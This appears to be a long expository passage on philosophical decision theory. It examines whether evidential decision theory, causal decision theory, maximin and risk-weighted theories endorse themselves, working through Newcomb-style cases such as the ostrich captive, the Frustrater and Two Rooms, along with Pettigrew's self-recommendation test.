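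Sue treats her choice of box as a sure sign of the forecast. After she looks at the red switch, EDT gives these values:

| Red switch | Take A | Take B |
|---|---|---|
| **On** | $100 | $67 |
| **Off** | $33 | $0 |

EDT therefore requires her to take A whether the switch is on or off. The green switch works the same way with the boxes reversed, so if she looked at that one, EDT would require her to take B. Before she looks, taking either box and looking at either switch are each worth $50, and EDT permits all four. Sue can decide which box EDT will require by deciding which switch to look at. If she starts out equally confident that she will take each box, CDT instead remains indifferent between them whatever she sees.

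Sue loses nothing by EDT's own measure, so her case does less damage than the transparent boxes to the claim that EDT endorses itself. It still challenges the defence from new evidence, because if what Sue learned really gave her a reason to prefer box A, it should matter what she learned. Wells adds that if Sue had a partner who shared her winnings and looked at the other switch, the two would fight over which box to take, and both would have known this in advance.

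### The ostrich case

An EDT agent who pays not to look is at least trying to prevent a later choice. Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case in which no later choice depends on what the agent pays for. In their example, John's captors have privately tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they will eventually free him unharmed, and if it landed tails, they will torture him. First they put him through two rounds in which a light turns either red or green. In each round, the chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads.

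Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device to show red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he will make the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he learns that he would also have paid in an earlier round, so he may have rigged the red light he now sees. A rigged light carries no information about the coin, so the red light is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. To get exact figures, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin toss, which makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other, so that John never has the same experience twice. His credence in torture is then 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. He cares much more about torture than about a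 dollar or two, so under EDT he should pay.

We can imagine 200 captives in John's position, where the coin lands tails for exactly half of them and the frequencies of the lights exactly match their probabilities.

| | Red lights among the 100 facing torture | Red lights among the 100 going free | Share of red lights that precede torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody pays** | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| **Everybody pays when the light is red** | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

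Paying adds nine red lights to each group. This makes a red light a weaker sign of torture, but the captors still torture 100 people. Isaacs and Levinstein compare it to paying a company that predicts your migraines to send you false alarms as well, so that each warning worries you less. EDT would not recommend buying the false alarms, since they don't change your risk of a migraine. But you would be glad to learn that you had already bought them, because the warning you just received might then be false. John in effect pays now to get evidence that he paid before, which would make his own red light a weaker sign of torture.

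CDT and functional decision theory both recommend that John keep his money. Since functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, one-boxers can reject EDT's advice to pay. EDT itself would recommend against paying if John could choose a policy before the first light, because the probability of torture would be one half under either policy, while paying at every red light would cost him $1.09 on average. However, John expects to lose his memory, and Meacham's test excludes people who expect to forget things. The case therefore counts against EDT mainly because its advice seems wrong, and only secondarily as a failure of self-endorsement.

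The calculation depends on how John should reason about which round he is in. According to a view that Michael Titelbaum named the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. His credence in torture would then be about 0.84 whether or not he pays, and EDT would recommend keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that most philosophers reject the thesis, and that the bright and dim lights make it irrelevant anyway. For readers who think memory loss is a failure of rationality, they offer a variant in which John has a twin who is sure to make the same choices.

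An evidentialist could also require acts to be ratifiable, meaning that an act must still look best on the assumption that you have decided on it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they object that such requirements sometimes rule out every available act. They also argue that introspection, which some evidentialists think removes the correlation in Newcomb's problem, does not help John, because what matters is the choice he actually makes.

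Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich" for a theory that recommends manipulating your beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes you think everything is fantastic. EDT does not recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that anything is fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, and say that they object to the advice to pay, whatever one calls it. In his book, Ahmed lists as one of EDT's unorthodox features that it recommends options that "scramble their own signals of bad news", and he finds this defensible.

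That position is at least consistent. Someone who gives up $1,000 for good news about a box whose contents are already fixed can hardly object that paying the dollar does nothing to prevent John's torture. But one-boxers find the million more often than two-boxers, whereas captives who pay are tortured exactly as often as those who don't.

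## The causal view and where it stops endorsing itself

Causalists and evidentialists agree that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. Causalists point out that two-boxing gains $1,000 in either case, and so does adopting CDT now instead of EDT. In other problems, however, an agent who knows she follows CDT would pay to avoid using it for a later choice.

### The case for holding the contents fixed

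The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the causalist's idea by contrasting efficacious acts, which help to bring about a good outcome, with auspicious acts, which are signs of one. Usually the same acts are both, but they differ in a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins who reason alike and cannot communicate. Each twin does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If you cooperate, you learn that your twin is probably cooperating too, but you haven't made her do so. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis observed that each twin faces a Newcomb problem, with the other's choice in place of the prediction.

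The change from EDT to CDT is small, as Gallow shows. Divide the things you care about into factors K, which your act cannot influence, and factors C, which it can. EDT's value for an act is then the sum, over every combination of K and C, of

Cr(K | A) × Cr(C | K, A) × u(A, K, C)

The first credence reflects the evidence your act gives you about how things already stand, and the second reflects what your act would bring about given how they stand. Skyrms's formulation of CDT keeps the second and replaces the first with the unconditional credence Cr(K). A causalist therefore still uses evidence about what her acts lead to, such as evidence that studying helps people pass exams.

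Isaacs and Levinstein objected that, under CDT, two-boxing can have a value of $901,000 for an agent who believes that two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000. A causalist can reply that only the difference in value between the options matters, and that this difference is $1,000 no matter how confident the agent is that she will take both boxes.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adapts the argument about a friend who has looked inside the opaque box, replacing the friend with your better-informed self. On this version, you should choose now what you know you would choose if you knew the box's contents. Even a perfectly reliable predictor makes no difference for the causalist, because someone certain to win the million by taking one box would still have won $1,000 more by taking both.

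However, holding fixed what you cannot influence sometimes guarantees a loss. In a case of Ahmed's that Kment discusses, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and either act places a bet on whether they determined that you would keep it down. If they did, raising it pays $10 and keeping it down pays $1. If they didn't, raising it costs $1 and keeping it down costs $10. CDT recommends raising your arm because that leaves you $9 better off in either case. But if you raise it, the past and the laws evidently didn't determine that you would keep it down, so you are certain to lose $1. If you keep it down, you are certain to win $1.

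Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports CDT but that this case counts against it. CDT still endorses itself here, because the option it recommends comes out $9 ahead whatever you believe about the past. Self-endorsement can fail only when the ranking of the options depends on what you expect to do.

### The Frustrater

Death in Damascus is a case of this kind. Gallow supposes that Death is right about 90% of people who go to Damascus and 60% of people who go to Aleppo, and that living is worth 10 and dying 0. If a is your credence that you will go to Aleppo, then

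U(Aleppo) = 9 − 5a

U(Damascus) = 1 + 5a

Aleppo scores higher when a is below 0.8, and Damascus scores higher when it is above.

Neither city is safe, so it is hard to say what CDT has got wrong. *Why Take Both Boxes?* (Spencer and Wells 2019) adds a safe option. You may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has distributed $100 between the boxes to thwart you.

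| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take A** | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| **Take B** | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| **Take the envelope** | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The two boxes together contain $100 in every column, so U(A) and U(B) add up to 100 whatever your credences are. At least one of them must therefore be 50 or more, and the envelope is worth 40, so CDT never recommends the envelope. EDT does recommend it, because taking a box is strong evidence that that box is empty.

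Spencer and Wells think a rational agent must take the envelope. They assume that she can't randomize, or that the Frustrater punishes her if she does. They also give a realistic case with the same structure, in which a commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which highway is faster varies from day to day. Commuters tend to think alike, so the highway she chooses is probably the slow one.

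Causalists can't rely on Lewis's reply that the predictor reserves the riches for irrational people, because the total on offer is always $140. Appealing to a better-informed self doesn't help much either. Someone who knew the contents would never take the envelope, because one of the boxes always holds at least $50, but you don't know which box she would take. Spencer and Wells describe three boxes in a row. The middle one holds $9, and the outer two hold $0 and $10 in an unknown order. A better-informed self would never take the middle box, yet it is the rational choice, and CDT agrees if you think the two orders are equally likely. Deferring to your better-informed self works only if you can tell what she would choose, as you can in Newcomb's problem.

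Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, so they need to explain why CDT is right in one case and wrong in the other. They argue that a quantity can guide your choice only if you can know that some option maximizes it, and would still know this supposing you choose that option. In Newcomb's problem, you can know that you will take both boxes and that this is best by CDT's measure. In the Frustrater, if you are confident that you will take a particular box, you will think the other box is better.

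Their view has a drawback for two-boxers, as another of their cases shows. You press a white or a black button with either hand, and receive whatever is in the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects you not to choose. It correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones. You get a $5 bonus for using your right hand, so whatever the boxes contain, pressing a given button with that hand pays $5 more. Spencer and Wells nevertheless recommend using the left hand, because left-handed presses average $50 and right-handed ones $15.

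They therefore reject the usual premise for two-boxing, that you should never choose an act that another act causally dominates. They argue instead that two-boxing is rational because you can know that it will in fact yield more than one-boxing, and you will still know this after you decide.

### Two Rooms

Many causalists do not share the intuition about the envelope, so Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, looked for an argument that doesn't depend on it. In his case Two Rooms, an agent receives $35 if she enters Room 1 and faces the Frustrater if she enters Room 2. The Frustrater has already predicted what she would do in Room 2. She knows all this, and she knows that she always does what CDT recommends.

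She can therefore be sure that she would not take the envelope in Room 2. She doesn't know which box she would take, but she thinks the Frustrater probably does. To value entering, CDT considers each way the money may be distributed and asks how she would probably choose if it were distributed that way:

U(Room 2) = Cr(A holds $100) × Cr(she takes A | she enters and A holds $100) × 100
+ Cr(B holds $100) × Cr(she takes B | she enters and B holds $100) × 100
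+ Cr(each holds $50) × 50

If the Frustrater is almost perfectly reliable, she is nearly certain that one box holds the whole $100 and that she would take the other. Room 2 is then worth close to $0, so she takes the $35. In a less extreme example, Spencer gives a credence of 0.4 to each box holding the $100 and 0.2 to an even split. If one box has all the money, she is 20% likely to take it. The value of Room 2 is

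0.4 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 26

which is still less than 35. She gives up a sure $40 for a sure $35 because she expects to choose badly in Room 2.

Once inside, though, she would value at least one of the boxes at $50 or more. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explains the discrepancy. CDT evaluates her present options without counting what they are evidence for, but it treats her future acts like any other future event. Before she enters, the fact that she would take box A counts as a sign that box A is empty, but it no longer does once she is standing in front of the boxes.

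Spencer does not blame her for entering Room 1, because someone who would probably pick an empty box is right to prefer $35. He thinks her mistake is being the kind of agent who follows CDT in Room 2, since a perfectly rational agent never needs protection from her own way of choosing.

### The Guaranteed Principle

The argument relies on a principle about preferences between decisions. A decision guarantees an amount if the agent knows of a particular option that would yield it, and forces an amount if she knows that every option would yield it. According to Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to a decision that forces a smaller amount. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35, so she should prefer Room 2. (William MacAskill's similarly named Guaranteed Payoffs is a different principle, about choices in which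 you are certain what every option will yield.)

Spencer derives the principle from the idea that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. She would prefer a forced $40 to a forced $35. Adding options to the forced $40 can't make it worse for her, because she can ignore them. The Frustrater is the forced $40 with the two boxes added as options.

The principle does not apply to people who expect to choose irrationally, because they may have good reason to avoid temptation. Spencer also excludes people who expect their values to change or expect to lose information. But a causalist can't use the first exception to excuse the agent in Two Rooms. She knows that she always follows CDT, and if CDT is correct, anyone who always follows it chooses perfectly rationally.

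One-boxers might reject the principle because it resembles causal dominance. Spencer thinks causalists have no such reason, since the extra options in Room 2 don't affect the $40 in the envelope. Causalists could object that she should be choosing among whole sequences, such as entering Room 2 and then taking box A, and that CDT would rank at least one of those sequences above Room 1. Spencer replies that these sequences aren't options for her, because she can only choose a room now and will have to choose again if she enters Room 2.

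### Keeping CDT or adopting a fixed rule

Spencer compares rooms, but his calculation extends to criteria. The extension below applies his figures to a question he does not discuss.

Suppose the agent is about to face the Frustrater, who has already made its prediction. She may keep CDT or adopt a fixed rule that names what she will take. With the credences from the $26 example, CDT gives these values:

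| Option | Value by CDT's scoring |
|---|---|
| **Adopt "take A"** | 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = $50 |
| **Adopt "take B"** | 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = $50 |
| **Adopt "take the envelope"** | $40 |
| **Keep CDT** | $26 |

CDT ranks itself last. This differs from the familiar point that a causalist would like to bind herself before the predictor examines her, because here nothing she adopts can still affect the prediction.

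The near-automatic argument for self-endorsement fails here because it requires an agent to know which act each criterion would lead her to perform. An agent who is certain that she follows CDT can't also be certain which box she will take. If she were certain she would take a particular box, she would expect it to be empty, and CDT would recommend the other one. Keeping CDT is therefore not equivalent to adopting either "take A" or "take B".

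The alternatives are no more stable. If she becomes confident she will adopt "take A", then "take B" scores higher. Even when "take the envelope" is the only alternative to CDT, expecting to adopt it is evidence that each box holds $50, which raises the value of keeping CDT. If the predictor is nearly perfect, the two options tie when she is 80% confident of adopting the envelope rule. So CDT recommends against itself for someone who expects to keep it, but doesn't firmly recommend a replacement. Two Rooms avoids this instability because the prediction concerns what she would do in Room 2, and entering Room 1 need not be evidence about that.

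Ahmed describes a similar choice in *Frustration and Delay*. One of two boxes holds $1 million, and a brain scan has already determined which box you will ultimately take. You can take either box now, or take a free $1,000 and choose between the same boxes in five minutes. CDT recommends declining the $1,000, although the only foreseeable effect is that you end up $1,000 poorer.

Spencer notes that his calculation may not hold for versions of CDT that use imaging, including Joyce's. To suppose that you enter Room 2, you shift your credence from each possibility in which you enter Room 1 to the most similar possibilities in which you enter Room 2. In some of these you take box A and in others box B, so you need a rule for dividing the credence between them. On Lewis's view, you divide it in proportion to your original credences, and Spencer's calculation stands. On a rival view, you divide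 it equally between the two boxes.

With a nearly perfect Frustrater, the rival view makes Room 2 worth about $50 × (1 − c), where c is your credence that you will enter it. At c = 0.3, this equals $35, so you are indifferent between the rooms. Spencer points out that indifference also violates the Guaranteed Principle, which requires a strict preference for Room 2. The rival view doesn't help CDT in the choice of rules either, because someone certain that she will keep CDT has no credence to shift and still values keeping it at close to $0.

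### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Many causalists respond to unstable cases by saying that a rational agent doesn't act on her first calculation. Solomon credits this approach to Arntzenius, Joyce and Armendt, who draw on work by Skyrms. The agent calculates the value of each option and becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose the best one. She then revises her credences about the prediction accordingly, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, she ends up 80% confident of going to Aleppo. Both cities are then worth 5, and CDT permits either.

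The method requires you to have credences about your own acts while you deliberate. Isaac Levi argued that this is impossible because deliberation crowds out prediction, but Joyce defends such credences. Armendt (2019) also uses this kind of deliberation in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, and argues that unstable problems are not counterexamples to CDT.

Solomon favours the approach but finds that it does not lead you to take the envelope. Leaning towards the envelope makes the boxes look better, so your credence that you will take it falls to zero. In the symmetrical case, you end up equally confident of taking each box and value each at $50. You still expect the Frustrater to have foreseen your choice, and the argument about Two Rooms depends only on that expectation.

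According to Solomon, Joyce has claimed that the Frustrater is equivalent to a case of Ahmed's in which you can choose between Damascus and Aleppo by flipping a coin that Death cannot predict. Solomon disagrees, because flipping the coin is as risky as choosing a city, while the envelope carries no risk. He thinks the envelope appeals to people because they are risk-averse, and he shows that a risk-averse form of CDT can recommend it.

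He uses a theory of Lara Buchak's, in which an option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement weighted by a function of your credence that you will do at least that well. Suppose the function squares your credence, and you are 50% confident that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 25% confident that it predicted each box. Each box is then worth 50 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = $31.25, which is less than the envelope's $40. If you deliberate to an equilibrium and the Frustrater is 90% accurate, you end up about 85% confident that you will take the envelope.

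Solomon's own figures don't support his conclusion that a risk-averse causalist will expect $40 in Room 2 and so will enter it. If she is only 85% confident of taking the envelope, and will otherwise take a box that is probably empty, she should expect about $35.20 on average. With the same weighting for risk, the prospect is worth about $30 to her, so she would choose the sure $35. She also can't become certain of taking the envelope, because if she were 90% confident that the Frustrater had predicted it, each box would be worth $45.25 to her and she would want a box again.

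Causalists who think this kind of risk aversion is irrational can dismiss the appeal of the envelope as a mistake. Solomon concedes that this does not obviously explain why entering Room 1 seems wrong. He suggests that causalists might adopt a plan-based form of CDT proposed by Gerard Rothfus in 2022, which satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms, though not in every case.

### Requiring an act to be ratifiable

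Causalists, like evidentialists, can require acts to be ratifiable. For them, an act is ratifiable if it maximizes CDT's expected value on the supposition that you choose it. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem. No act in the Frustrater is ratifiable, since supposing that you take one box makes the other look better, and supposing that you take the envelope makes both boxes look better. A strict ban on unratifiable acts would therefore rule out every option in that case.

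A weaker rule is to choose a ratifiable act if there is one, and otherwise the act with the highest evidential value. This rule recommends both two-boxing and the envelope. Someone who followed it would expect to take the envelope in Room 2, and so would enter.

Spencer and Wells reject this rule because of a case of Skyrms's with three shells, J, K and L. A reliable predictor has filled them as follows:

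| | Predicted J | Predicted K | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose J** | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| **Choose K** | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| **Choose L** | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only J is ratifiable, because anyone who expects to choose K would prefer L, and vice versa. The rule therefore requires you to take J for about $1, even though you could expect about $9 from either of the others. Spencer and Wells object that the rule treats ratifiability as infinitely valuable, even though being ratifiable doesn't make an option any better.

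Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, show how hard it is to justify both two-boxing and taking the envelope. They double the money in the Frustrater's boxes to $200 and add the option of paying $20 for the envelope. A second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expected you to pay. Paying is like one-boxing, since taking the envelope for free would leave you $20 better off whatever the predictors did. If both predictors are perfect, the evidential values are $0 for either box, $40 for the free envelope and $60 for paying.

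EDT recommends paying and CDT recommends a box. Borchert and Spencer argue that anyone who accepts both two-boxing and the original envelope should take the envelope for free, but taking it for free doesn't maximize either theory's value or any weighted average of the two. Gallow's revision of CDT, which counts news about how much an act would improve things, also recommends a box. A theory of Spencer's recommends paying. So does the weaker ratifiability rule, because none of the four options is ratifiable.

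### When a foreseeable loss is not irrational

Causalists can also accept that CDT leads to Room 1 and deny that this is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view on which a sequence of choices is rational if each choice is rational when the agent makes it. So an agent may make no mistake and still end up with less than she could have been sure of getting. Spencer agrees that this can happen and illustrates it with a case he calls Ahmed's Insurance.

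A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a $50 debt if it expected her to take both. After she chooses, but before she looks inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
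|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet "right"** | $75 | −$125 |
| **One box, bet "wrong"** | $25 | $25 |
| **Both boxes, bet "right"** | −$15 | −$15 |
| **Both boxes, bet "wrong"** | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable and she is initially 50% confident that the opaque box holds $50. Whether she takes one box or both, CDT will tell her to bet that the predictor was right. Knowing this, she values taking one box at 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 125 = −$25 and taking both at −$15. She takes both and loses $15 for certain, although one-boxing and betting "wrong" would have guaranteed her a $25 gain.

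Spencer sees nothing irrational in this. He treats her earlier and later selves as two players in a game, each with her own credences about the opaque box. Whatever the other does, the earlier self does better by taking both boxes and the later self does better by betting "right". They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the sure loss does not show that either of them chose irrationally.

Two Rooms has no conflict of this kind. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, both selves assign $50 to entering Room 2 and taking a box, $40 to entering Room 2 and taking the envelope, and $35 to entering Room 1. Both therefore rank every sequence through Room 2 above entering Room 1, but an agent who knows that she follows CDT enters Room 1.

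## Guaranteed outcomes and the general test of self-recommendation

EDT and CDT fail to endorse themselves when an agent's credences change between adopting a criterion and acting on it, or when she can't tell what her criterion will lead her to do. Maximin uses no credences, and in Newcomb's problem it recommends both two-boxing and itself. It still recommends itself when the agent doesn't know which decision problem she will face, although several more sophisticated criteria do not.

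### When the predictor cannot err

Maximin recommends two-boxing only because one-boxing might yield nothing. Suppose instead that the predictor never makes a mistake and you are certain of this. The wiki article *Newcomb's problem* has a payoff table for this case, which labels two of the four outcomes impossible: taking one box and finding it empty, and taking both and getting $1,001,000. If you count only the outcomes compatible with each act, one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so maximin recommends one-boxing.

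If you think there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor has made a mistake, maximin switches to recommending both boxes, because one-boxing could leave you with nothing. Under EDT, the same doubt changes the value of each act by only a tenth of a cent.

Whether maximin switches at all depends on how you describe the states. The standard rule takes the lowest figure in each row of the payoff table, which gives these results:

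| Predictor | States in the table | Worst case of one-boxing | Worst case of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can err** | Box full; box empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Can err** | Prediction right; prediction wrong | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Cannot err** | Box full; box empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Cannot err** | Prediction right | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Both descriptions of the states give the same verdict as long as the predictor can err, but different verdicts when it can't. A table with the states "full" and "empty" still has an entry for taking one box when it is empty, although you are certain that this won't happen, but if the states are "right" and "wrong", the table loses its "wrong" column, which contained the entry that made one-boxing look unsafe.

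Causalists have a reason to keep the states "full" and "empty", since your choice has no influence on them. If the box is empty, taking only that box would get you nothing, however sure you are that this won't happen. An evidentialist can answer that an outcome you are certain to avoid is not a risk. Maximin ignores credences, but it doesn't avoid this dispute, because the two sides can disagree about what an act guarantees.

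Maximin recommends itself on either view. If you count every entry in the payoff table, adopting maximin guarantees $1,000 and adopting EDT guarantees nothing. If you count only compatible outcomes, maximin and EDT both lead to one-boxing and guarantee $1,000,000, while adopting CDT guarantees $1,000. Maximin fails to recommend itself only for someone who counts every entry when choosing boxes but only compatible outcomes when choosing criteria. With an infallible predictor, she would expect maximin to make her take both boxes for $1,000, so maximin would recommend adopting EDT.

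### Why a correct criterion should recommend itself

When you know which problem you face, almost any criterion endorses itself. Pettigrew examines a harder case, in which you must choose a criterion before you know which problem you will face. He first set out the idea in a blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022), as an alternative to a common way of criticizing decision theories.

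The usual criticism describes a series of choices in which following a theory leaves you worse off for certain. For example, someone who follows maximin prefers a sure 1 unit of utility to a gamble that yields 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. She also prefers a sure 1 to a gamble that yields 3 if it doesn't rain and 0 if it does. If she faces both choices, she ends up with 2, but she would have had 3 whatever the weather if she had taken both gambles.

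Pettigrew doesn't find this convincing, because a tool that works badly in one situation may make up for it in others. Pettigrew (2025) gives an example in *Lecture 4*. A tennis player has an even chance of winning her match, and a bookmaker sells bets that cost £1 and pay £3. A very risk-averse agent declines every such bet. If the bookmaker offers her one bet on the player winning and another on the player losing, she misses a certain profit of £1. But suppose it is equally likely that both bets will be on the player winning, so that someone who accepts them could lose £2. Before she knows which pair she will get, the agent prefers declining everything to every other plan she could carry out, so by her own standard, avoiding the possible loss is worth missing the certain profit.

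To judge a criterion fairly, then, you have to weigh how it does in some problems against how it does in others. You could average its performance over all problems, but the blog post points out that this assumes expected utility theory from the start, since an average is an expected value with equal credences. Because weighing good results against bad ones is the job of a decision theory, Pettigrew concludes that the only way to avoid begging the question against a criterion is to weigh the results with that criterion. The criterion fails by its own standard if it still ranks another one higher.

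Pettigrew also argues more directly that a self-undermining criterion can't be correct. A correct criterion forbids exactly those options that are irrational. A self-undermining criterion forbids its own use, so if it were correct, using it would be irrational. But it can't be irrational to use a criterion that is always right about what is rational. Pettigrew allows that it might be unwise to use a correct criterion that is too complicated to apply, but he sets this aside by assuming that whoever adopts a criterion will in fact choose an option it permits.

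Pettigrew and colleagues add that a self-undermining theory puts its followers in a dilemma, because it recommends one option when the choice arrives but would earlier have recommended a strategy of choosing another. They quote David Lewis's comparison, from a different debate, to a consumer magazine whose advice you could not fully trust after it rated a rival a best buy and itself unacceptable.

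They are more cautious than the 2023 paper about how widely this applies. They suggest that "perhaps" a correct theory must avoid such dilemmas, at least when the way you choose neither affects nor gives evidence about which problems you face or what the options are worth. A causalist can therefore still reply that a correct theory may advise against its own use when a predictor rewards people for using another.

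### The proof for expected utility theory

Each problem in Pettigrew's main test has two options and two states, with utilities between 0 and 1, so four numbers describe it. Dividing the utilities in the medicine example by ten gives (0.9, 0.3; 0, 1), with the first medicine's two results before the semicolon and the second's after it. You know you will face some problem of this form, but not which one.

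Let p be your credence in the first state, s₁, and let μ(D) be your credence that you will face problem D. Write G(D) for the option that criterion G leads you to choose in D. If there are finitely many possible problems, expected utility theory gives G the score

Score(G) = Σ μ(D) × [p × u(G(D), s₁) + (1 − p) × u(G(D), s₂)]

where the sum runs over all the problems. The expression in square brackets is the ordinary expected utility of the option that G selects in D. The proof takes three steps.

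1. In each problem, expected utility theory selects an option with the highest expected utility, so no other criterion has a larger figure in the brackets.
2. The weights μ(D) are never negative, and they are the same whichever criterion you adopt.
3. Adding up the weighted figures therefore gives expected utility theory a score at least as high as any other criterion's.

Pettigrew uses an integral instead of a sum because there are infinitely many problems of this form. The result holds for every value of p, every distribution over the problems and every way of breaking ties. It concerns expected utility theory as L. J. Savage formulated it in 1954, in which the states are independent of your choice.

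The theory also endorses your own credences. In the lecture's example, Verity is one-third confident that a tennis player will win and doesn't know what price a bookmaker will ask for a bet on the player. If Verity maximizes expected utility and every price is equally likely, she will delegate the decision only to another expected utility maximizer who is also one-third confident.

Pettigrew assumed in 2023 that the problem you face gives you no evidence about the state of the world. In real life it might, since being offered a particular medicine could be evidence about your illness. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that expected utility theory also recommends itself in such cases, provided that, before choosing, you update on the fact that you face that problem. They still assume that the options are independent of the states.

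### Criteria that are sensitive to risk

The proof works because expected utilities add up across problems, but the risk-weighted values in Buchak's theory, which Solomon applied to the Frustrater, don't. In the blog post's example, the theory weights each possible improvement by the square of your credence that you will get it. You are equally likely to face either of two problems, each with two equally likely states.

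| | Utility in first state | Utility in second state | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First problem, option A** | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| **First problem, option B** | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Second problem, option C** | 4 | 19 | 11.5 | 7.75 |
| **Second problem, option D** | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7.5 |

The risk-weighted theory selects A in the first problem and C in the second. Before you know which problem you will face, a strategy of choosing A and C gives you an equal chance of 3, 4, 6 or 19. Its risk-weighted value is

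3 + 0.75² × 1 + 0.5² × 2 + 0.25² × 13 = 4.875

The strategy of choosing B and D gives you an equal chance of 2, 7, 8 or 9, and is worth

2 + 0.75² × 5 + 0.5² × 1 + 0.25² × 1 = 5.125

The theory therefore recommends a strategy that goes against its own advice in both problems. Much of C's appeal is the chance of getting 19. If you know you face the second problem, this chance is one half, and the improvement from 4 to 19 gets a weight of 0.25. If you don't know which problem you face, the chance is one quarter and the weight falls to 0.0625, half of what simple averaging would give it.

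One such pair of problems might be bad luck, so Pettigrew tested the theory against the whole range of two-option, two-state problems, giving them a uniform distribution and setting p at 0.3. The risk functions he tested raise credences to a power m. Exponents above 1 make an agent risk-averse, exponents below 1 make her risk-seeking, and an exponent of 1 gives expected utility theory. He found that each function except the neutral one, with an exponent of 1, ranks some others above itself:

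| Exponent of the agent's own risk function | Exponents it ranks above its own |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | between 0.5 and 1.1 |
| **0.7** | between 0.7 and 1.03 |
| **1** | none |
| **1.5** | between 1.05 and 1.5 |
| **2** | between 1.2 and 2 |

An agent who squares her credences would prefer to be somewhat less risk-averse, though she still ranks her own theory above expected utility theory. Agents who use either of the two risk-seeking functions rank expected utility theory above their own.

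A risk function sometimes ranks a more extreme one above itself. Pettigrew found that when the only uncertainty is about the price of a bet, the squared function ranks an exponent of 2.1 above itself for some distributions over the price. He also hasn't proved that every risk function except the neutral one fails the test. If some others passed, he says, the test might only limit which attitudes to risk the theory should permit.

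Pettigrew and colleagues later proved a broader result about a pattern of preferences that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Together, these preferences violate expected utility theory but are consistent with Buchak's theory.

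The investor has an 11% chance of being offered a choice between a certain £1 million and a 10/11 chance of £5 million. If she would take the gamble when offered it, her theory conflicts with itself in the case where she otherwise receives £1 million. If she would take the certain million, her theory conflicts with itself in the case where she otherwise receives nothing, because her instructions to her stockbroker then give her either an 11% chance of £1 million or a 10% chance of £5 million, and she prefers the second. If she is exactly indifferent when she gets the offer, adding £1 to each outcome of the gamble recreates the conflict. Any theory that permits Allais's pattern and treats a lack of preference as indifference will therefore undermine itself for some credences about which problem the agent will face.

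A defender could reply that these credences are contrived and nobody has them. Pettigrew and colleagues compare this to the complaint that people rarely meet the bookmakers in arguments about incoherent betting, and suggest that even a possible conflict may reveal an inconsistency. They also checked more natural cases, with nine values of p, fifteen exponents from 0.5 to 2 and twenty-five distributions over utilities. In every combination, the risk-weighted theory ranked some other strategy above its own. They have no general theorem about how widespread the failure is.

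Defenders could also say that their theory was never meant for choosing criteria. However, each choice between strategies has the same probabilities and payoffs as some ordinary choice between gambles, so they would have to explain why the theory should treat the two differently. They could instead give up conditionalization, so that learning which problem you face changes your credences and the theory's choices then match the strategy it prefers. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that this would work but consider giving up conditionalization a serious drawback.

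### Criteria for imprecise credences

Some philosophers think a person's evidence is often too weak to justify an exact credence, so they represent her beliefs by a set of credence functions. In another blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022), Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks the first of two states is between 30% and 40% likely. She can choose an option with utility 13 in the first state and 0 in the second, or one with utility 0 in the first and 7 in the second. The second option has the higher expected utility if the first state is 30% likely, and the first option does if that state is 40% likely.

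Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases.

| Rule | Rules out an option when |
|---|---|
| **Midpoint expected utility** | another has higher expected utility at the middle of the range |
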